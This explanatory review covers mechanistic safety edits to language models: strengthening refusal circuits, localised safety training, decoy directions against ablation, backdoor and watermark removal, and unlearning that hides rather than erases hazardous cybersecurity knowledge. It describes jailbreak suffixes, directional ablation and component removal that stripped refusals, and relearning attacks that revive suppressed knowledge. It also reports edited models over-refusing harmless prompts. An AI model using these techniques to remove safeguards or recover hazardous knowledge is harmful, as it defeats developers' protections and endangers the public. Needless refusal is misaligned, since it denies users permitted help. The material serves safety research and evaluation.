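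In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) come closest to testing a safety behaviour. They studied AI agents that ask the user questions when an instruction is already clear. In all five models tested, changing one value in the residual stream turned 72% to 100% of these questions into actions. They then trained either all layers or only the layers around that point, on the same corrections.

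| Model | Training only the located layers | Training all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed every test in three runs | Stopped asking some necessary questions in all three |
| Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-Nemo-12B | Stopped asking even when the request was ambiguous | Usually passed |
| OLMo-3-7B | Lost too many necessary questions | Passed |
| Phi-4 | Passed in some runs and failed in others | Passed |

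The team wrote two rules in advance to predict which models would benefit from localised training, and both failed. Good causal evidence for a location therefore doesn't guarantee that training there will work better.

### Detection heads, safety neurons and refusal heads

Chu and colleagues made the most direct attempt at a lasting edit based on a refusal circuit. They used 51 pairs of prompts that differ in one word to select three groups of components.

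*Harmful detection heads* pay more attention to the harmful word than to its replacement. If $A_h(x)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to that word from the last token of prompt $x$, the head's score is:

$$D_h = \operatorname{mean}\big[A_h(x_{\text{harmful}}) - A_h(x_{\text{neutral}})\big]$$

The other two groups depend on a refusal direction $d_\ell$ for each layer. This direction is the difference between the layer's average residual stream while the model answers the harmful prompts and its average while the model answers the neutral ones. *Refusal heads* are the attention heads whose output $o$ points most strongly along this direction, as measured by $\operatorname{mean}\langle o, d_\ell\rangle$. *Safety neurons* are the MLP neurons that score highest on the same measure.

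These scores only describe what the components do, so the team tested the components with interventions. Setting detection heads or safety neurons to zero sharply reduced what the refusal heads wrote along the refusal direction, while zeroing random components barely changed it. The second and third columns below show, for each model, how much of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution was explained by the exchange of detection-head outputs described earlier.

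| Model | Neutral output into harmful run | Harmful output into neutral run | Safe answers under attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% | 77% → 98% | 38.8% → 45.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% | 53% → 87% | 69.4% → 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% | 36% → 62% | 31.6% → 48.3% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% | 10% → 18% | 19.7% → 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% | 30% → 70% | 18.8% → 28.0% |
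| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% | 53% → 89% | 26.1% → 35.9% |

The last two columns show the effect of the edit. Because each component's output is a product with its weights, multiplying the weights by $\alpha$ also multiplies what the component writes:

$$W_h \leftarrow \alpha W_h, \qquad w_j \leftarrow \alpha w_j$$

The team doubled the output weights of the top 3% of detection heads and refusal heads. For some models, they also multiplied the output weights of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. The edit adds no computation when the model runs.

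The attack appends an optimised string of characters to each harmful request. With strings optimised against the unedited models, the best combination for each model raised the average share of safe answers from 42% to 86%. The rise from 43.2% to 69.7% given in the first section comes from a harder test, in which the team optimised new strings against the edited models, so an attacker who adapts to the edit removes a good part of the gain. (The 69.7% counts Qwen3 at 83%, a figure from another comparison in the study, instead of the 89% in the table.)

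The reported average loss of accuracy on four benchmarks is 1.7%, although the individual scores give an average of about 2.0 percentage points. But Qwen2.5 lost 7.7 points on a test of physical common sense, and Llama-2's perplexity rose from 11.6 to 18.4. Stronger scaling made models safer in some cases and less safe in others. Raising the factor for safety neurons from 1.5 to 2.5 increased Guanaco's safe answers under attack from 40% to 83%. In Qwen3, with only attention heads scaled, raising the factor for detection heads from 2 to 4 cut safe answers from 94% to 2%, far below the unedited model's rate.

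Llama-3 is the exception in the patching test because its refusal heads hardly respond to its detection heads. Yet doubling only its detection heads raised the share of safe answers from 72% to 97%. In Guanaco, where the pathway was much stronger, the same edit raised it only from 6% to 8%. As with the factual edits, the strength of the located pathway did not predict how well the edit worked, though six models are too few for a firm conclusion.

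### Better detection or just more refusal?

An edit could make a model safer under attack by strengthening its response to harm or by making it more likely to refuse any prompt. The toy model from the first section shows how to tell these apart. As before, the rest of the network contributes −5 and a positive total means refusal. Suppose an attack reduces head A's contribution to 3 and head B's to 1, and that on a harmless prompt with alarming words, A contributes 1 and B contributes 2.

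| Prompt | Unedited | A doubled | Constant 3 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, under attack | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless, alarming words | −2 | −1 | 1 |

Both edits restore refusal of the harmful request, and only the harmless prompt reveals the difference.

Chu and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 harmless prompts written to look harmful. Refusals rose in five of the six models, from 34% to 41% on average. They call the increases modest and suggest that scaling sharpens the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Only Llama-2's results fit that suggestion, since it refused fewer of the harmless prompts. Mistral's refusals rose by almost 17 points, so at least part of its safety gain probably comes from a general shift towards refusal.

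This drawback was partly predictable from the heads' behaviour. In the three models the team checked, the detection heads' signal was roughly three to four times as strong on harmful prompts as on harmless prompts that look harmful. The refusal heads were less selective. In Llama-2, their signal was only 1.6 times as strong on harmful prompts as on ordinary harmless ones, so doubling these heads also strengthens the refusal signal on harmless requests.

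A comparison with steering provides some evidence that scaling the located components does more than increase refusals in general. In three models, adding the refusal direction to the residual stream raised the average share of safe answers from 62% to 83%, while scaling the components raised it to 98%. But the comparison leaves out refusals of harmless prompts, so the scaled models may have refused more prompts of every kind. A human annotator who did not know which model wrote each answer rated 68% of answers as safe before the edit and 94% after it. The instructions counted incoherent answers as safe, so part of that gain could come from the edit making more answers incoherent.

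Chu and colleagues compared removing the located components with removing random ones, but did not make the same comparison for strengthening. A fair control would scale random heads and neurons from the same layers, tune the factor separately for each random set, and compare safety at equal rates of refusing harmless prompts. A more specific test would scale the detection heads by two while holding the refusal heads and safety neurons at their original outputs. If the proposed pathway produces the safety improvement, most of that improvement should disappear.

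### Selecting refusal neurons before safety training

The second way to make an edit last is to train only the located parameters. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in models with little or no safety training: base versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. These models already refuse some harmful requests, and the team looked for the parts responsible for those refusals.

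One method trains a mask rather than ranking neurons. The mask has a switch for each row of every MLP weight matrix, and training sets the switches while the model's weights stay fixed. The objective rewards masks for which the selected rows alone produce refusals and the remaining rows alone do not, and it penalises each additional selected row. The switches are either on or off when the model runs, but the gradient calculation treats them as continuous so that training can adjust them.

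The selected sets contained less than 1% of the rows. On 50 harmful prompts, the selected rows alone produced a refusal every time, while the complete models refused only 48%, 35% and 16% of the time. Yu and colleagues interpret the selected rows as a complete refusal circuit. However, the mask was trained only on harmful prompts, so a set of rows that refuses everything would also score 100%. The selected rows also refused far more often than the complete models, which suggests that the search partly created a way of refusing instead of only finding the one in use.

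Removing rows gives better evidence, though its strength varies across the three models. In Llama, removing the selected rows raised the rate of harmful answers from 48% to 91%, while removing a random set of equal size left it at 49%. In Qwen, removing the selected rows raised the rate from 33% to 89%, but removing random rows raised it to 64%, more than half of the same increase. The comparison used only one random set per model.

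Independent searches of the same model produced sets of components with an overlap of only 0.26. Like the audit by Eswar and colleagues, this shows that different sets can support refusal. Yu and colleagues also tracked a set through safety training, starting each search from the previous result. The overlap between successive sets fell from 0.98 to 0.78, which may mean that the circuit drifts during training. These overlaps are hard to compare with 0.26 because starting from the previous result makes successive sets more similar.

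For the safety training itself, the team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights $W$ and adds the product of two small trainable matrices, $B$ and $A$. The mask $M$ has ones for selected rows and zeros elsewhere, so only those rows can change:

$$W' = W + MBA$$

The table compares this with LoRA on all attention and MLP layers and with the same update applied to an equal number of randomly chosen rows. The first number in each cell is the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, and the second is the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts that contain alarming words. SFT is supervised fine-tuning.

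| Model and training | Before | All layers | Random rows | Selected rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 50.3 / 0.8% | 17.0 / 18.8% | 18.9 / 2.8% | 5.7 / 1.6% |
| Llama, DPO | 50.3 / 0.8% | 17.0 / 2.8% | 6.9 / 3.6% | 0.6 / 3.2% |
| Qwen, SFT | 34.0 / 5.2% | 0.6 / 28.4% | 20.8 / 5.6% | 6.9 / 6.8% |
| Qwen, DPO | 34.0 / 5.2% | 0.0 / 34.8% | 0.0 / 8.0% | 0.0 / 17.6% |
| Mistral, SFT | 39.6 / 0.8% | 0.6 / 7.6% | 9.4 / 5.2% | 2.5 / 5.6% |
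| Mistral, DPO | 39.6 / 0.8% | 16.4 / 4.8% | 37.7 / 2.0% | 7.6 / 5.6% |

Averaged over the six comparisons, models trained only on the selected rows gave 3.9% harmful answers and refused 6.7% of harmless prompts. The figures were 8.6% and 16.2% when all layers were trained, and 15.6% and 4.5% when random rows were trained. Training random rows also reduced over-refusal relative to training all layers, so the reduction seems to come mainly from changing fewer parameters. Selecting the rows improves safety. In four repeats of supervised fine-tuning, training the selected rows led to fewer harmful answers than training random rows in every model, by 7 to 15 percentage points. In Qwen with DPO, however, training random rows was equally safe and led to less than half as many refusals of harmless prompts.

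Accuracy in mathematics and general knowledge shows a similar pattern. Training the selected rows lowered accuracy by no more than 1.4 points on any benchmark, but training random rows also did little damage. Under supervised fine-tuning, training all layers lowered Llama's accuracy in school mathematics by 4.6 points. That also changed the attention layers, so comparing training the selected rows with training all MLP rows would show the effect of restricting the update more clearly.

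Low over-refusal can also mean that a model has learned less about harm. XSTest includes harmful requests worded to resemble its harmless ones. Under supervised fine-tuning, Llama answered 64.5% of these harmfully before safety training, 62.0% after training the selected rows and 50.5% after training all layers. The selective edit therefore barely helped where harmful and harmless requests are hardest to tell apart. When trained with a rival method that targets a different set of safety neurons, Llama gave no harmful answers on HarmBench but refused 86.4% of the harmless prompts. An evaluation that omits either the harmful or the harmless prompts can therefore make a poor edit look good.

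### A defence built on a false direction

Chu and colleagues chose neurons by how strongly they write along a measured direction. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) show in *Decoy Direction Optimization* how misleading such a measurement can be. Their method protects models with public weights against directional ablation by corrupting an attacker's estimate of the refusal mechanism while leaving the mechanism itself in place.

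The edit repurposes a few MLP neurons that normally contribute little. When the activation has a high value along the refusal direction, each of these neurons writes a large vector perpendicular to that direction. Activations on harmful prompts then differ from those on harmless prompts mainly along these decoy directions. The decoys are optimised so that a simulated ablation leaves the model's output unchanged, while other loss terms preserve the refusals and the answers to harmless requests.

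A simplified example shows how ablation can then miss its target. Let the first number in an activation be the refusal signal and the second the decoy. In the protected model, harmful and harmless averages differ at a late layer by (3, 30), so the measured direction has length 1 at about (0.10, 0.995). Ablation at every layer has already removed the decoy by the time the late layer adds its refusal signal, so the activation there is (3, 0). The projection then leaves:

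$$(3, 0) - 0.30\,(0.10,\ 0.995) \approx (2.97,\ -0.30)$$

About 99% of the refusal signal survives, because the researcher measured the direction while the decoy was present.

In Llama-3-8B, the defence cut the rate of harmful answers under standard ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%, and it kept the rate below 10% in all six model families tested. Random perpendicular decoys lowered the rate only to 72.3%, so the optimisation matters. The protection weakens when an attacker remeasures the direction after each ablation, with a worst rate of 65%, compared with 58% for the best defence that requires retraining. The defence also gives little protection against attacks that reword the request persuasively.

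The edit slightly increased over-refusal, lowering the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama-3 answered from 94.8% to 91.6%. The team then removed another direction, estimated from harmless prompts that the model had refused, which raised the share to 99.2%. One of the models defended by retraining answered only 20.8%.

The protected model, whose construction is known, is a counterexample for interpretability research. Its difference in means strongly separates harmful from harmless prompts, yet ablating that direction hardly affects refusal. A monitor based on it would mostly track the decoy, and a search for neurons that write along it would probably rank the decoy neurons first. Strengthening those neurons would add to the false signal without strengthening refusal. A researcher who saw the ablation fail could also wrongly conclude that refusal in this model does not depend on a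 direction at all. The original direction is still there, but comparing the two sets of prompts no longer reveals it.

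## Testing whether a removed behaviour is really gone

The decoy defence leaves a refusal mechanism working but hides it from the standard measurement. Developers can create the same situation by accident when they try to remove something from a model, such as a false claim about who built it, a backdoor (a hidden response to a secret trigger) or hazardous knowledge. They edit the model, try a few dozen prompts, see no trace of the behaviour and conclude that it is gone, but it may only have become harder to detect.

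### Four outcomes that look alike

If a test no longer detects the behaviour after an edit, there are four possible explanations. The behaviour may be gone, or the model may now express it in words the test doesn't count. The mechanism may be suppressed but still present, so that a little training can revive it. Or the edit may have damaged the model so much that it does many things badly, including the targeted behaviour. The table gives a test for each.

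| Outcome | Test | Result that points to this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Varied prompts that played no part in the edit, with a checked judge reading the full answers | The behaviour appears in a new form |
| Suppressed but recoverable | Brief retraining, alongside a model that never had the behaviour | The edited model regains it faster than the other model learns it |
| General damage | Broad ability benchmarks, including some with written answers | Scores fall on unrelated tasks |
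| Gone | All three | None of these results |

The outcomes can also occur together, since an edit can damage a model and still leave the behaviour recoverable.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an example of rewording in *From Latents to Wires*. They tried to stop Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, from identifying itself as Qwen. After they *closed*, or knocked out, a first group of components, its answers named Alibaba, the company that makes it, instead of Qwen. A search for the word "Qwen" would have counted this as a success, just as a phrase search misses refusals that have turned into deflections.

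The judge's definition of failure matters as much as its accuracy. Jin and colleagues counted any claim to be Qwen or to come from Alibaba as a failure, so an edited model that claimed to be another company's product would pass. Their result shows that one claim disappeared, not that the model describes itself correctly.

They checked their judge, a Claude model, against a human reviewer on 250 answers from their own removal runs. Half the answers contained the target, and the judge and reviewer agreed on 249 of the 250. But the judge read only the final answer. In the runs where a model reasoned first, 96 of the 97 distinct cues that guided the search were in the reasoning, so a target could remain there without counting as a failure.

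### How little a clean test proves

Suppose an edited model still shows the behaviour on a share $p$ of prompts. The chance that $n$ independent prompts all come back clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is good once $n$ is above about 30.

| Prompts without a failure | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
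|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After ten clean answers, the behaviour could still appear on a quarter of prompts. Even after 100, the true rate could be 3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in a million relevant requests.

These bounds are optimistic. They assume that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the model will receive, but researchers usually write test prompts in a few styles. They also assume that the judge catches every failure. If it misses one failure in five, the bound for ten prompts rises from 26% to 32%.

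Prompts that guided the edit provide almost no evidence that the behaviour is gone. Jin and colleagues kept closing components until their search prompts produced no failures, so zero failures on those prompts only shows that the search reached its stopping point. The evidence comes from the held-out prompts, of which there were ten for each watermark and refusal experiment but only three for each experiment on what a model claims about itself. All nine experiments of the second kind ended with no failures, but each result taken alone is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 63%.

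### A watermark with a known location

Nobody knows exactly where a trained model stores a behaviour such as refusal, so researchers can't check whether a search has found the right place. Jin and colleagues therefore implanted a behaviour in a known place, by letting training change only eight MLP neurons in layer 30 of Qwen3.5-4B. They trained the model to say that two plainly different strings were equal whenever the prompt contained the phrase "harbor copper violin". Developers can use a secret response like this as a watermark to recognise copies of a model. On 100 new prompts with the phrase, the training raised the share of false YES answers from 0% to 96%.

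The search starts from the answers that still show the watermark. A language model picks out the word that gives the watermark away, here "YES". Each component $c$ then receives a score for how strongly it pushed the model towards that word just before the model wrote it:

$$\delta_c = \langle x_c, v\rangle - \operatorname{mean}_r\, \langle x_c^{(r)}, v\rangle$$

Here $x_c$ is what the component writes to the residual stream, and $v$ is the direction at that layer that makes "YES" more likely. The second term averages the same quantity over comparable answers $r$ without the watermark, which removes the contribution of components that push towards "YES" whether or not the watermark is present. The score resembles Frank's output attribution, but $v$ comes from the *Jacobian lens*, a linear estimate of how later layers transform what a component writes before it reaches the output. The score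 can therefore include some of a component's indirect effects.

A high score only makes a component a candidate. The team closes it, runs the search prompts again and normally keeps it closed if at least one failure disappears and the total does not rise. Closing a component may fix one prompt and break another, which suggests that the model has a second route to the same answer. The search then follows that route. Repeating the search addresses the problem that backups cause for methods that score every component once in the intact model. After the last failure disappears, a *restoration* pass reopens the components with the weakest scores, as long as the watermark does not return and the model does no worse on ten general tasks.

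Jin and colleagues ran this search on two versions of the watermark. The second had three routes, with eight neurons in each of layers 10, 20 and 30, trained so that each route could produce the watermark alone or with the others. Table cells with three numbers give the values before the edit, after removal and after restoration.

| | One route | Three routes |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons changed by the implant | 8 | 24 |
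| Components closed | 9 | 315 |
| Implanted neurons among them | 2 | 7 |
| Components still closed after restoration | 1 | 148 |
| Held-out prompts showing the watermark, out of 10 | 10 → 0 → 0 | 10 → 0 → 0 |
| Held-out ability checks passed, out of 10 | 10 → 10 → 10 | 10 → 5 → 6 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 81.3 → 80.4 → 81.7 | 79.5 → 54.3 → 64.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.3 → 74.3 → 74.2 | 74.5 → 72.3 → 74.3 |

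With one route, the search worked very well. Two of the implanted neurons scored highest on every search prompt, and restoration reopened everything except one of them. Because the team knew where the implanted neurons were, this is much better evidence for the scoring method than a drop in the behaviour would be.

The experiment also shows how much of a mechanism can remain after its output stops. Seven of the eight implanted neurons kept their trained weights in the final model. Either the closed neuron carried most of the signal, or the others could not produce the watermark without it. Jin and colleagues did not retrain the edited model, so we don't know whether the watermark would return easily. The model from before the implant is the ideal comparison for testing this. A researcher could train both models on a few watermarked examples and see whether the edited one learns faster.

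The three-route result is harder to call surgical. The implant had never changed 308 of the 315 closed components. Restoring the original weights of the 24 implanted neurons would have removed the watermark without side effects, so the search's solution was far from the best one. One possible reason is that the target's wording shifted during the search, from "YES" to "True" and then to "Exactly", which may have led the search to close components the model uses to express agreement in general. The team also did not close random sets of 315 components for comparison, so part of the effect on the watermark could come from closing that many components, whichever they were.

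Jin and colleagues suggest that developers might defend against removal by training safety behaviour to be widely dispersed and entangled with general ability, so that an attacker could not cut it out without ruining the model. The watermark experiment supports this idea only indirectly, since it tested a single artificial behaviour and the team ran one search on each version. Dispersal also might not protect against other kinds of edit.

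### Component removal and directional ablation on refusal

The team also applied component removal and directional ablation to refusals of requests for fictional adult writing. They tested Qwen3.5-4B and the larger GLM-4.7-Flash, which they ran with reasoning off and on. The table pools the refusal counts from these three configurations and gives the range of changes in benchmark scores, in percentage points. The figures for component removal were measured after restoration.

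| | Directional ablation | Component removal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals left on 16 search prompts | 1 | 0 |
| Refusals left on 30 held-out prompts | 2 | 0 |
| Instruction following | −1.9 to +0.9 | −23.3 to −4.8 |
| General knowledge | −0.4 to +0.6 | −12.5 to −6.5 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | +0.1 to +0.9 | −8.2 to −2.7 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that component removal eliminates refusals that ablation leaves behind, but harms instruction following more. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger. Both leftover refusals on the held-out prompts occurred after ablation, which would happen about a quarter of the time if the two methods were equally effective. Zero refusals in 30 prompts is also consistent with a true refusal rate as high as 9.5%, or higher if the configurations shared prompts. The instruction-following benchmark has 541 prompts, so chance cannot explain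 a loss of 23 points.

The comparison also put ablation at a disadvantage. To give both methods the same prompts, the team estimated each refusal direction from only five or six pairs, whereas Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts of each kind. A direction estimated from so few prompts is more likely to reflect accidental features of those prompts and to miss other forms of refusal.

The same experiment shows why a small ability check is not enough. After restoration, all three configurations passed all ten general tasks, yet their instruction-following scores were 5 to 23 points below the originals. These results do not conflict, because passing ten out of ten tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of 26%. Restoration had also used those ten tasks to decide which components to reopen.

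In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post about switching off backdoors in 16 models, Harabor, Ye and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. The results for the three-route watermark fit this finding. After restoration, the model scored within 0.2 points of the original on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but still scored 15 points lower on following instructions in writing.

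Removing components does not always cause heavy losses. Certain prompts make GLM output the false claim that it is Claude, and after restoration, removing this behaviour left all three benchmark scores within about a point of the original. The loss probably depends on how much circuitry the target behaviour shares with the model's other behaviours.

### Knowledge that remains after unlearning

*Unlearning* methods train a model to forget chosen material, such as information useful for cyberattacks, while keeping its other abilities. The usual test is a set of multiple-choice questions, and a model that scores at chance appears to have forgotten the answers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available unlearned models and found that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

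*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study from 凤凰网, describes a test of 23 unlearned models on 1,987 cybersecurity questions. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to 25%, the level of guessing. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

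The second score avoids one way of failing the first. A model can keep the information but lose the ability to match an answer to its letter, or acquire a habit of choosing badly. A high rank does not prove knowledge either, because a correct answer may read more naturally than the wrong ones. Shone and Dunlap therefore compared the neurons of unlearned models with those of the same models before unlearning, and intervened on the differences.

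The methods hid answers in two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and sets off activity that disrupts the rest of the computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way. In other models, the correct answer seems to form in the middle of the network, but changes near the output suppress it. Neurons that are normally active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active and, with one method, several hundred times as active.

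Two interventions support this account. In several models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some suppressed answers back in first place. For two unlearning methods, the team used directional ablation to remove a single direction along which unlearning had shifted the activations. This raised the share of questions with the correct answer in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%. The ablation would not have had this effect if the ability had been absent rather than suppressed.

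The small number of neurons is informative because a single fact usually depends on many. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap report that for 15 of the 18 facts they tested, it took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons to make a model get the fact wrong. If a few dozen neurons can restore answers on many different topics, unlearning has probably left most of the neurons behind the individual facts unchanged and added something that blocks them.

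The results do not show that the other nine models erased anything. A model could fail both tests because its training had disrupted the answers more thoroughly. The study also covers factual knowledge in multiple-choice form, so we can't infer from it how often edits to a behaviour such as sycophancy are equally shallow.

Hidden knowledge can also be found without looking inside the model. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), a Microsoft Research post, reports that models that passed standard tests of forgetting gave different results when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3% of tests, which is a maximum rather than a typical rate.

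### Retraining as a test

Researchers suspected that unlearning was superficial before these studies. In 2024, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* examined RMU, which works largely by adding a lot of irrelevant activity to the residual stream when the model processes hazardous topics. Removing this activity restored much, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap have now found similar mechanisms in a larger set of methods.

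In October 2024, Deeb and Roger studied this question without examining the models' internals. According to 凤凰网, they retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models should have forgotten, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Since the retraining did not include these facts, the models must have retained most of them. Testing on the retrained facts would not have shown this, because the models could have simply relearned them.

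*Erase or Hide?* (2025) used five unlearning methods to reduce a small Llama model's accuracy on chosen facts to 0%, then retrained the resulting models. Retraining on ordinary instruction data unrelated to those facts restored some of the knowledge in most of them. A developer could therefore undo unlearning by accident during a routine update.

The two kinds of retraining do not always give the same result. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a small number of relevant examples fully restored the forgotten knowledge, but irrelevant examples did not. Retraining on cybersecurity also restored knowledge of biology, and vice versa, which suggests that unlearning in the two fields relied on a shared block. A good test therefore includes both relevant and unrelated training data.

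Retraining raises a difficulty of its own, since a model may learn the missing material during the test. The share of the loss that returns is:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{retrained}} - A_{\text{edited}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{edited}}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a model's accuracy is 75% originally, 30% after unlearning and 66% after retraining. Retraining therefore recovers 36 of the 45 lost points, or 80%. If a similar model that never saw the material rises from 30% to 48% with the same retraining, new learning or better test-taking can explain 18 of those 36 points, and only the other 18 suggest hidden knowledge.

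The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tested protein models whose developers had kept certain data out of their training from the start. The filtering selectively reduced the targeted ability, but the effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can evidently produce an ability even in a model that had no hidden copy of the filtered data, so the informative measure is how much faster an edited model recovers the ability than a model trained without that data.

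A failed attempt to recover a behaviour is weak evidence that it has been erased. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that some unlearning methods slowed relearning under some training settings, but none of the tested methods prevented it once the researchers varied the settings enough. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) describes a new relearning attack that succeeded against the same kind of image classifier on which standard attacks failed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that the field cannot currently certify that any unlearning method achieves true removal.

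Most of these studies test the removal of facts. For a behaviour, a researcher can retrain the model on one form of it and test for others, as with separate sets of facts. If sycophancy is really gone, brief training on flattering replies about poems should not make the model agree with false statements about history any sooner than the same training would in a model without that tendency. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the idea to toxic language. It measures toxicity before and after retraining, after removing the shift that unlearning added to the activations, and after adding optimised text to the prompt.

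### Regions built to be removed

All the edits described so far start from a finished model, in which the target may share components with everything else. Developers can instead decide during training where a capability will be stored. Cloud and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach as *gradient routing*, which lets only chosen parameters change when the model trains on a given kind of data, so that what it learns from that data collects in those parameters. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) explored an improved variant because harmful data is hard to label. Filtering such data out of the training set relies on accurate labels, and even a few harmful documents that slip through might teach a large model something dangerous.

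The largest test so far comes from AE Studio, a research company, and Anthropic. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a few extra neurons to every MLP layer for each sensitive subject. Each group of extra neurons forms a module, and the layer's output is the sum of a general part and the modules in use:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{core}_\ell(h) + \sum_{i\in S}\mathrm{module}_{\ell,i}(h)$$

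$S$ is the set of subjects whose modules are switched on. When the model trains on virology, it uses both the core and the virology module to predict the text, but updates change the module more often than the core. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module, so the model works well with or without it. Deleting a module after training removes the model's knowledge of its subject.

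In the main experiment, the team trained models with 800 million parameters on general text and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. They measured a model's ability by finding the point in an ordinary model's training at which it predicted text equally well. Deleting a subject's module removed the model's ability in that subject almost as effectively as never training on it, while performance on general text stayed close to the ordinary model's.

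The team then retrained the models on the removed subjects. Models with deleted modules resisted recovery about as well as models trained on filtered data, but models treated with MaxEnt, a method that unlearns after training, returned almost to the level of a model trained on everything. Studies of unlearning alone lack this comparison with filtered models, which shows how much a model can gain from retraining without hidden knowledge. The comparison covers only one unlearning method, though.

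The modules may not be essential. Another approach, which trained the general model on filtered data and then trained a separate, deletable LoRA adapter on each subject, performed about as well in the main experiment. Both approaches keep most or all of the sensitive learning out of the general weights. However, several modules could be switched on together without loss, while combining adapters made the model worse. Deleting a module also removed more of its subject than filtering or adapters did when half of the training data had no labels, because learning from unlabelled text on a subject still went mostly into the relevant module.

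As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, those with a sensitive subject removed fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on that subject. However, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A large enough model may work out some of the missing material from related fields.

The approach has to begin before training, so it cannot repair an existing model. It also needs data that developers can sort by subject, which is easier for virology than for a tendency such as sycophancy, which may appear in any conversation. Roland and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and Anthropic has not used it in its production models. The experiments measured how well models predict text. How to train a modular model to follow instructions is still an open question, and developers usually add refusal at that stage.
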